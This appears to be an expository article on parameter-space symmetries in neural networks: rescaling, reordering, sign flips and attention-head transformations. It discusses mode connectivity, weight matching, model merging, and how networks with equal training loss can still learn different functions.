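Reordering gives a finite number of copies, but relu also has a continuous symmetry. For any positive number α, relu(αz) = α·relu(z), so we can multiply a unit's input weight by α and divide its output weight by α without changing the function. The first unit of the small network could have weights (1, 3), (2, 1.5), (3, 1) or any other positive pair whose product is 3, and these pairs form a curve.

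The function stays the same along this curve, but it can change on a straight line between two of its points. The average of (1, 3) and (3, 1) is (2, 2), which gives an output of 4 for the input 1, when the correct output is 3. For the same input, the average of (0.1, 30) and (30, 0.1) gives about 227. In *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025) derive examples in which this increase in error along the line, called a barrier, has no upper limit.

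Many training programs use weight decay, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. If a unit has weights w and v with wv = 3, then

w² + v² = (w − v)² + 2wv = (w − v)² + 6.

The sum of squares w² + v² is smallest when w = v = √3, where it is 6. At (1, 3) it is 10. *PathProx* (2022) states the general result as the Neural Balance Theorem: when the sum of squared weights is as small as possible for a given function, the input and output weight vectors of every relu unit have equal length. Weight decay therefore selects one point on each curve. It doesn't favour any ordering of the units, because reordering them doesn't change the sum.

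Without weight decay, the starting weights determine the point where training ends. Under squared error, each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other weight, so w² and v² change at the same rate and their difference stays constant. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018) proves this for whole networks trained in infinitely small steps. A unit that starts at (2, 0) keeps a difference of 4 and reaches an output of 3 at about (2.37, 1.27), while a unit that starts with equal positive weights reaches it at (√3, √3).

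Programs usually estimate the slope from a random sample of the examples at each step, a method called stochastic gradient descent. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) shows that the resulting noise also drives a simple model with this symmetry towards balanced weights. If we instead add random kicks of constant strength to the weights, they drift along the curve, much as a noisy ball drifts around the rim of the Mexican hat. Sampling noise varies with position on the curve, so it can drive the weights towards one point even when the error is the same all along the curve. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) extends the result to a wider class of continuous symmetries.

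Scaling also differs from reordering because it changes how gradient descent proceeds, even though both preserve the training error. Suppose the first unit outputs 3 for the input 1, and we take one gradient step of size 0.01 on the squared error to move that output toward 4. Starting from weights (1, 3), the output rises to about 3.2. Starting from (0.1, 30), it rises to about 21. *Path-SGD* (2015) notes that two networks related by scaling can compute very different functions after a single update. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) uses this difference by moving a network to equivalent weights that are better for training.

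### Sign flips and attention heads

Some networks use the S-shaped function tanh in place of relu. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the sign of all of a unit's input and output weights leaves the network's function unchanged. For a layer of 512 units, these sign flips and the reorderings together give about 10¹³²⁰ copies. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) reports that, under known conditions, two tanh networks compute the same function only if reorderings and sign flips turn one into the other.

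ReLU networks can also compute the same function with different weights and biases that scaling and reordering can't turn into each other. For example, relu(0·x − 1) and relu(0·x + 0) are both 0 for every x.

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have larger families of equivalent weights. A transformer contains attention heads, which determine how much each part of a text affects the processing of every other part. The order of the heads within a layer makes no difference. Each head has a query matrix and a key matrix, and the attention depends only on their product, so we can multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix M and cancel the effect in the key matrix. If the head's queries and keys are each 64 numbers long, M has 4,096 adjustable entries. The matrices that produce the head's output allow a similar change.

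Design details can restrict which matrices M we can use. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) notes that some ways of encoding word positions do this. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one key matrix, and *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) shows that these heads must then use the same M.

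### A spare unit joins the copies

In the two-unit network, no continuous path connects the two orderings without changing f. The first unit's input weight would have to pass through zero on its way from 1 to −1, and at that point the one remaining unit could not compute f alone. A third unit removes this obstacle. If it starts with an output weight of 0, we can change its input weight freely, and the swap then takes three steps:

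1. Set the third unit's input weight to 1, then gradually transfer the output weight of 3 from the first unit to the third.
2. The first unit now has an output weight of 0. Change its input weight to −1, then transfer the output weight of 5 from the second unit to the first.
3. The second unit is now free. Change its input weight to 1, then transfer the output weight of 3 from the third unit to the second.

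During each transfer, the two units involved have the same input weight and the sum of their output weights stays constant, so the function never changes. At the end, the first two units have swapped places and the third is spare again. Zhao, Walters and Yu report a proof by Şimşek and colleagues that one extra unit per layer is enough to connect all the reordered copies of a tanh network that had no superfluous units.

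The number of separate end states depends on the network's size as well as the function it learns. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) describes the solutions of very large networks as wide connected valleys. In such a valley, as on the rim of the Mexican hat, no single setting of the weights is an attractor unless something like weight decay selects it.

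### Removing the symmetry by design

Lim and colleagues built networks whose units are not interchangeable. In one design, they held some of each unit's input weights at random values throughout training, with the fixed weights in different positions for each unit. In the other, they replaced activation functions like ReLU with one that mixes the units through a fixed random matrix. They trained pairs of networks from different random starts, with the same fixed numbers in both, and averaged each pair's weights.

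With fixed weights, the averaged networks performed well, sometimes with no barrier. They did better than averages of ordinary networks whose units Lim and colleagues had first reordered to match. The mixing function lowered the barrier less. The fixed weights had to be large, with a typical size of 1, compared with about 0.03 for the trained weights. A related method in *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization* (2024) performs similarly and has fewer settings to tune.

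Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, explain why small fixed weights fail. If the fixed weights are all zero, each unit lacks access to a different set of inputs, so reordering the units is no longer a symmetry of the design. But in real images, a unit with no access to one pixel can often recover that pixel's brightness from neighbouring pixels. Two units may therefore be able to compute the same feature on every image the network receives, even though they would differ on arbitrary inputs.

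They tested this by copying two random numbers into some of a network's 20 inputs and leaving the rest at zero. Each unit received only a random selection of the inputs, about 15 per cent on average. When each number appeared in ten inputs, most units received a copy of it, and separately trained networks had a high barrier between them. When each number appeared in only one input, many units did not receive it, and the barrier was low. The network design was the same in both cases, so whether the units were interchangeable depended on the data.

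Bürgin and colleagues call neurons identifiable if separate training runs consistently assign the same feature to the same neuron. This can happen even when every neuron could compute every feature, because training tends to favour small weights. If one unit receives a signal at full strength and another receives it at a tenth of the strength, the second needs a weight ten times as large to compute the same feature, so training will usually assign the feature to the first.

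Large fixed weights have a similar effect. For one unit to replace another, its trainable weights must first make up the difference between their fixed weights. The penalty for a swap grows roughly with the square of this difference. But if the data vary in only a few independent directions, many units have nearly the same fixed weights along those directions, and swapping them costs little. Bürgin and colleagues measured this in networks with 64 units per hidden layer and large fixed weights, by comparing the training accuracy of averaged networks with that of the originals:

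| Independent directions in the data | Accuracy lost by averaging |
|---|---|
| 2 | 46.4 percentage points |
| 8 | 15.7 percentage points |
| 32 | 6.1 percentage points |

Large fixed weights make a network identifiable, but they also determine most of what each unit computes, which leaves less for training to change. Bürgin and colleagues prove that when the trainable part is small enough, the network cannot represent some functions.

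### Weights or function as the target

Reordering the hidden units doesn't change the function a network computes, so the training error stays the same. Weight decay is also the same for every ordering, so reordering preserves both the training dynamics and the measure of success. Someone who wants a network only for its predictions has no reason to prefer one ordering to another, and should count all the reordered copies as one solution. Counting them separately would give a network with a single hidden layer of 512 units at least 10¹¹⁶⁶ goals, all with the same predictions.

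But the target of training often includes more than one function. In the small example, training checks only the outputs for 1 and −1. The function 4 − x also gives 3 and 5 there, so a network that computed it would have no training error either. However, for the input 0, it gives 4 and f gives 0. Reordering hidden units cannot turn one function into the other, and a user who cares about the input 0 would accept at most one of them. The target set of training is all weights with low error, while the user wants a function that also works on later inputs.

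The order of the hidden units matters when something outside the network refers to them by position. Setting the first unit's output weight to 0 leaves 5·relu(−x) in one copy and 3·relu(x) in the other. A researcher's note that the first unit responds to positive inputs is true of only one copy. The result of merging two networks by averaging their weights also depends on which units occupy the same positions. In each case, the symmetry returns if we apply the same reordering to the instruction, the note or the other network.

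The order of the units can also be evidence of where a network came from. Further training usually changes the weights without rearranging the units, so a network and its descendant remain similar unit by unit. Zhu and colleagues test for a shared origin by checking whether two networks' units, in their existing order, match better than expected by chance. The test identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 pairs formed from 21 language models. Shuffling a copied model's units would defeat this test without changing the model's answers, so Zhu and colleagues developed a second test that first matches the units by their activity.

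When a tool treats equivalent weights differently, this can also be a fault in the tool. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, studied programs that shrink a transformer by removing the attention heads with the smallest gradients. Multiplying a head's query matrix by a number and dividing its key matrix by the same number changes the gradients but leaves every prediction the same. In one model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, rescaling the heads changed which 22 the program removed, with four differing between the two versions. After the removal, one version was 94.84 per cent accurate and the other 50.92 per cent, about the same as guessing.

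Kim proves that rescaling can put the heads in any order of apparent importance, so the function the network computes does not determine the ranking. Measuring how the outputs change when each head is removed avoids this problem, and so does balancing the paired matrices before computing the gradients. With either method, equivalent weights led to the same choice of heads in every test.

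## Do separately trained networks reach the same solution up to symmetry?

Training a network twice from different random starting weights usually produces two networks that are about equally accurate but whose weights look unrelated. The two might still be nearly the same solution with the hidden units in a different order, though they are almost never exact reordered copies, because chance also affects the details of what each one learns. If they are nearly the same, the end states of training would nearly form a single orbit, and we could count them as one target for the same reason that we count exact copies as one.

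### The loss barrier

Researchers usually investigate this by measuring loss barriers. Let a and b be the weights of two networks, and let L be the loss, which is the average error on a set of examples. A network on the straight line between them has weights λa + (1 − λ)b, where λ runs from 0 to 1. The loss barrier is the largest value along this line of

L(λa + (1 − λ)b) − [λL(a) + (1 − λ)L(b)].

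The part in square brackets is what the loss would be if it changed steadily from one network's value to the other's. The barrier measures how far the actual loss rises above that. If the barrier is close to zero, the two networks are linearly mode connected.

Two networks can compute the same function even when the barrier between them is high. The two orderings of the two-unit network, for example, had a barrier of 17 between them. We therefore have to put the units of two networks in corresponding order before using the barrier to judge whether the networks reached the same solution.

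In 2021, Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that we can reorder the units of most networks trained by stochastic gradient descent so that no barrier remains between any two of them. The networks would then all lie in one low-loss region. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) describe the early evidence in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*. Entezari and colleagues had shuffled the units of a single trained network and measured the barriers between the shuffled copies. The distribution of these barriers was similar to that of the barriers between separately trained networks, as we would expect if separately trained networks differed mostly in the order of their units.

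### Matching the hidden units

To test the conjecture directly, we need a good ordering of the units. Suppose one run of the small network ends at (1, 3, −1, 5), listing each unit's input weight and then its output weight, and a second run ends at (−1.1, 4.8, 0.9, 3.2). The second network outputs 2.88 and 5.28 for the inputs 1 and −1, where the correct outputs are 3 and 5. If we average the two networks' weights without reordering the units, the resulting network outputs 0 and 0.4, and its mean squared error is about 15.

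Swapping the second network's units gives the weights (0.9, 3.2, −1.1, 4.8). This reduces the squared distance between the two sets of weights from 14.5 to 0.1. Averaging the matched weights gives a network that outputs 2.945 and 5.145. Its error is about 0.012, lower than the second network's 0.046.

Ainsworth and colleagues did this for large networks with weight matching, which searches for the ordering of units that brings the two sets of weights closest together. With several hidden layers, the best order for one layer depends on the order of its neighbours, and they proved that finding the best overall ordering is NP-hard. Their program instead improves one layer at a time until no change helps, which takes a few seconds to a few minutes. They also tried matching units that respond similarly to the same inputs, and training the ordering to lower the loss of the averaged network. The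 last method gave the best results but was by far the slowest.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, all three methods removed the barrier. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, weight matching removed it for ResNet-20, an image-recognition network, but only when the network was 32 times its usual width. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, matching reduced the barrier by at most 67 per cent.

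If a barrier remains after reordering, the conjecture may still be true, because the search may have missed a better ordering. Ainsworth and colleagues consider the conjecture practically impossible to disprove for networks of realistic width, given how many orderings there are. But they did show that it cannot hold for every set of weights with low loss, by constructing solutions that no reordering can connect by a low-loss line. Ordinary training does not produce these solutions, so the connections must depend partly on which solutions training finds.

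The target set of training can also depend on the training method, as well as on the data and the loss. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a small two-layer network and two widely used methods, AdamW and Muon. Both methods reach zero loss, but every continuous path between their solutions passes through weights with a higher loss, while a zero-loss path connects two solutions found by the same method. Zhang and colleagues also prove that in wide enough two-layer networks, the zero-loss solutions that satisfy a method's limits on the size of the weights form one connected set.

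### Connecting more than two networks

Being in the same orbit is transitive. If one reordering turns A into C and another turns B into C, then some reordering turns A into B. Having a low barrier is not transitive, because A and B can each have a low barrier with C but a high one with each other.

Sharma and colleagues therefore distinguish two versions of the conjecture. In the weak version, any two networks can be connected by reordering one of them, but network B may need one reordering to connect to network A and a different one to connect to network C. In the strong version, a single ordering of each network is enough to connect every pair. The strong version is closer to the claim that training has one solution up to symmetry. Sharma and colleagues argue that earlier experiments had tested only pairs and so supported only the weak version, although the formal statement by Entezari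 and colleagues is closer to the strong one.

To test the strong version, Sharma and colleagues trained three networks, matched A and B to C, and measured the barrier between A and B. If all three had been exact copies and the matching had worked perfectly, this barrier would have been zero. It was much higher than when they matched A directly to B, but it fell as the networks became wider. They conjecture that the strong version holds for wide enough networks, and point out that imperfect matching could explain part of the barrier.

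Ainsworth and colleagues had found no orderings that connected networks early in training. Sharma and colleagues' other main result came from taking the reordering that matched two finished networks and applying it to versions saved earlier in the same two runs. Without reordering, averaging two finished networks raised the error rate by about 70 percentage points. With the reordering from the end of training, the increase was between 3 and 8 points at every stage. The units therefore corresponded throughout training, but weight matching could not find the correspondence until late. In an equivariant system, a symmetry that connects two end states also connects the trajectories that lead to them. This holds approximately here, even though the two runs began from unrelated random weights.

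### Using more symmetries

Reordering is not the only way to change a network's weights without changing its function, so barriers can remain because a search considers too few symmetries. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, use four increasingly general kinds:

1. Permutations, which reorder units.
2. Semi-permutations, which can also split a unit. For example, relu(z) = relu(0.3z) + relu(0.7z), so two units can share the work of one.
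3. Orthogonal transformations, which are rotations and reflections. Every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a running list of numbers. If the network's normalisation step only divides this list by its overall size, we can rotate the list and undo the rotation in the weights that read it.
4. Invertible transformations, such as the changes to an attention head's query and key matrices that cancel each other out.

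They trained small transformers with six layers, some to classify images and some, in the style of GPT-2, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in books. They then measured the barrier between separately trained networks:

| Method | Images, CIFAR-10 | Images, CIFAR-100 | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Matching by activity | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Matching by weights | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
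| Learned matching, with only permutations for the running list | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, with rotations | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

With matching, the extra loss of 0.41 means that the network typically assigns the correct next token about two-thirds of the probability it otherwise would. Without matching, the fraction is about one seventy-seventh. Matching therefore makes the barrier between the language models much smaller but does not remove it.

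Learned matching starts from the result of weight matching and adjusts it to reduce the loss near the middle of the line. Finding a flat path is less surprising because the method searches for one directly. But the transformations don't change the function of either original network, so the networks had been separated mainly by how their weights represented their functions. Theus and colleagues found that the adjustments barely changed the order of the units and mostly refined the rotation.

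Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, extend the approach to networks that contain many subnetworks, called experts, and a gate that sets the weight of each one. Reordering the experts together with their gate scores, or adding the same amount to every score, doesn't change the network's output. After matching the experts and their units, they found low-loss lines between separately trained networks of this kind.

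### Averaging without any matching

In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) found that averaging two networks loses little accuracy if they are wide enough, even without matching their units first. Accuracy also stayed high when they shuffled one network's units at random before averaging. These findings are a problem for the simple account suggested by the earlier results, in which matching aligns two networks and the flat path between them confirms that they are versions of the same solution.

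We can see how this works by giving the small network four hidden units. Suppose network A uses only the first two and network B only the last two, and all their other weights are zero. Averaging halves every input weight and every output weight, so each unit contributes a quarter of what it did before. The averaged network computes

[f_A(x) + f_B(x)] / 4,

where f_A and f_B are the functions of the original networks. Both networks are still there, side by side, and the average adds up their answers. Combining the answers of several networks in this way is called an ensemble. If A and B both compute 3·relu(x) + 5·relu(−x), the averaged network outputs 1.5 and 2.5 for the inputs 1 and −1, and doubling its outputs gives the correct 3 and 5.

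In a network that classifies images, the outputs are scores for each class, and dividing all the scores by the same number does not change which class has the highest one. It does make the network less confident, which raises the loss. Ito and colleagues therefore rescaled the scores before measuring the loss, using a fifth of the test images to choose the scale and the rest to measure the result. Their barriers, averaged over three pairs of networks, were:

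| Networks | Width | Barrier without matching | Barrier with weight matching | Accuracy lost without matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, MNIST | 16 times | 0.013 | −0.003 | 0.5 percentage points |
| Simple network, Fashion-MNIST | 16 times | 0.056 | 0.155 | 2.5 percentage points |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16 times | 0.066 | 0.177 | 1.3 percentage points |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32 times | 0.087 | 0.173 | 2.7 percentage points |

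Fashion-MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing, and VGG-11 is another image-recognition network. The average barrier was higher with matching than without it in three of the four rows, though three pairs are too few for a precise comparison.

In real networks, the active units of two networks can occupy the same positions, but this is less likely in wider layers. Ito and colleagues found that only a small share of the units in their widest networks were strongly active. If each of two networks relied on 100 units in random positions, they would share about 20 positions in a layer of 512 units (100²/512) but only about one in a layer of 8,192. Shuffling one network's units at random does not change this expected overlap, which explains why random reordering does so little harm. Weight matching, by contrast, tends to put the active units of both networks in the same positions.

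The effect depends on weight decay, which helps keep unneeded units inactive. When Ito and colleagues reduced it from 0.003 to 0.0001, large barriers returned for VGG-11 and ResNet-20. Their result therefore does not apply to every wide network, and they tested it only on fairly simple image tasks.

In November 2026, part of the same team showed that matching can be used to reduce the overlap between the units two networks use. The method in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai, 2026) looks for the ordering under which each network's weights respond as little as possible to the other network's units. In the example with four units, if A and B both used the first two, this method would move B's active units to the last two positions, while weight matching would leave them in place.

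The test used pairs of VGG-11 networks of ordinary width, trained on CIFAR-10. The original networks were 86.7 per cent accurate on average. Averaging their weights without reordering gave 60.9 per cent, and weight matching gave 80.4 per cent. The new method gave 87.1 per cent, slightly above the originals' average, so this ensemble effect does not always need great width.

The method also works for networks that have learned different tasks. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai trained one network on handwritten digits and another on pictures of clothing, reordered one of them and added their weights. Adding the weights avoids the shrinking of the outputs, so in the four-unit example it would give f_A(x) + f_B(x). The outputs of the combined network were almost exactly proportional to the combined outputs of the originals. The two networks had clearly not reached the same solution, yet a suitable reordering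 let their weights share one network with little interference.

### A flat path between different functions

Even without spare units, a flat path can connect two different functions. For example, a network with no hidden units might compute ax₁ + bx₂ and be trained only on examples where x₁, x₂ and the correct output are all equal. For the example (2, 2), the network outputs 2(a + b), which is correct whenever a + b = 1. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) therefore both give zero loss, as does every point on the line between them. But for the new input (1, 0), the network outputs 1 with the first weights and 0 with the second.

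Moving along this line is an exact symmetry of the training loss, because the loss depends only on a + b, but it changes the function. The end states are therefore equivalent by the system's internal score but not for someone who cares about inputs where x₁ and x₂ differ, just as the two square roots were not equivalent for the user who wanted the positive one.

The height of the loss barrier between two networks is weak evidence about whether they compute the same function. The barrier can be high even when they do, if we have not found the transformation that aligns them. It can also be zero when the two functions agree only on the examples we used to measure the loss.

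### Differences that remain after matching

We can look for remaining differences between two networks by averaging their outputs instead of their weights. If one network were an exact reordered copy of the other, their outputs would be identical and averaging them would change nothing. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, November 2026) compared 50 pairs of ResNet-20 networks at 16 times the usual width. The individual networks were about 95.0 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10, and averaging the outputs of a pair raised this to 95.8 per cent. The networks in a pair must therefore have made partly different mistakes.

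The same study contains evidence that matching finds real similarities. Moving a network's weights a tenth of the way towards a matched partner raised its accuracy by about 0.18 percentage points, while moving them towards an unmatched partner or in a random direction brought no gain. These networks seem to have much in common, but they differ in more than the order of their units.

The differences are small on ordinary test images but can be much larger on inputs unlike those used in training. In 2022, Jeevesh Juneja and colleagues connected such differences to separate low-loss regions by fine-tuning many copies of BERT, a language model, on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights, so their units already corresponded. The fine-tuned models fell into groups, with low barriers within each group and high barriers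 between groups. On specially written test sentences, one group relied mainly on which words the two sentences shared, while another was more sensitive to grammar. A model that relies on shared words has trouble with "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", which contain the same words but do not imply each other.

### Counting brackets or matching them

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject sequences of brackets. They designed the task so that two different rules solve it perfectly. The counting rule accepts a sequence if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to match an earlier opening bracket. The sequence "(())" satisfies both rules, "(()" satisfies neither, and ")(" satisfies only the counting rule.

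The training examples satisfied either both rules or neither, so they favoured neither rule. All 270 networks reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on new examples of this kind. Li and colleagues then gave them 1,000 sequences that satisfied only the counting rule. One large group of networks accepted nearly all of them, and another rejected most of them. A small third group accepted a sequence if it began with an opening bracket, even though these networks did not use that shortcut on examples like those in training.

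The 270 networks differed in number of layers (one, two or three), attention heads per layer (two or four) and weight decay (three levels), as well as in random seed. No single-layer network learned the nesting rule, and the third group contained only single-layer networks trained without weight decay. But both rules appeared among networks with two or three layers, and the random seed was one influence on which rule a network learned.

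Accuracy in training conditions could not show which rule a network had learned, but its internal activity often could. Some attention heads treated the places where a sequence broke the nesting rule differently. Li and colleagues identified these heads using only examples like those in training, and networks that had them usually followed the nesting rule on the new sequences. Some of the heads worked against the nesting rule even though their presence predicted it, so the pattern was a useful sign of the rule but not its cause.

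### Equal loss before further training

Differences between networks can also stay hidden until further training. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. The data consisted of geometric statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The networks never saw the cities' coordinates, so they had to infer the cities' relative positions from these statements. All 278 finished with losses within 5 per cent of one another.

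Yang and Park then taught each network a new task, giving the angle between two lines drawn between pairs of cities. In the training examples, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were outside them. The test mixed cities from both groups and counted an answer as correct if it was within 10 degrees. The networks' best scores ranged from 7 to 50 per cent. Of the 278 networks, 216 scored too low to show any real ability to generalize, so the exact ratio between the highest and lowest scores depends partly on noise among the weakest networks. But the difference is too large for noise in fine-tuning to explain. When Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the networks fourteen times each, the strong and weak networks scored consistently, and only borderline ones varied much.

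The original loss was a poor guide to which networks would do well on the mixed test. Fifteen of the 278 networks scored at least 30 per cent on that test, and only two of those were among the 27 with the lowest loss. Accuracy on new questions within a single group of cities was not much better, since even the median network answered 89 per cent of them correctly.

To locate the difference, Yang and Park tried to transfer the ability from one of the best networks to two poor ones. Training the poor networks to imitate the good network's outputs on the original data left their scores on the mixed test at about 7 per cent. Training them to imitate its internal activity after the fifth of its six layers, and continuing to do so during fine-tuning, raised their scores to 28 and 27 per cent. Yang and Park found a similar effect in Pythia-160M, a small language model that its developers had trained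 several times with different seeds. Training a weak version to imitate a strong version's internal activity raised the weak version's score on a reasoning test from 25.6 to 40.3 per cent.

### Exact symmetry and equal loss

Let f(x; θ) be the output of a network with weights θ for the input x. If π reorders the hidden units, then

f(x; πθ) = f(x; θ)

for every x, including inputs that nobody has thought of yet. The two networks therefore have the same loss on every possible set of examples. If two networks merely have equal loss, we know only that their average errors match on one set.

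High accuracy is somewhat better evidence than equal loss that two networks agree, but only on familiar inputs. If two networks are each right on at least 99 per cent of some kind of input, they can disagree on at most 2 per cent of it, because at least one of them is wrong whenever they disagree. They could still disagree on any share of other inputs. A perfect counting network and a perfect nesting network agree on every training example used by Li and colleagues, but disagree on all 1,000 new sequences. No reordering of units could turn one into the other, because reordering doesn't change a network's answers, and these two networks give different answers for ")(".

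Two networks related by a symmetry compute the same function, but they may learn differently if trained further. If they differ only in the order of their units, fine-tuning preserves that relationship and they will score the same on any later test, provided that the training method treats all units alike and both networks see the same examples in the same order. Rescaling a unit's weights can leave the function unchanged but alters the effect of the next training step. Someone who plans to use a network as it is can count the rescaled copies as one solution, but someone who plans to fine-tune it may need to tell them apart.
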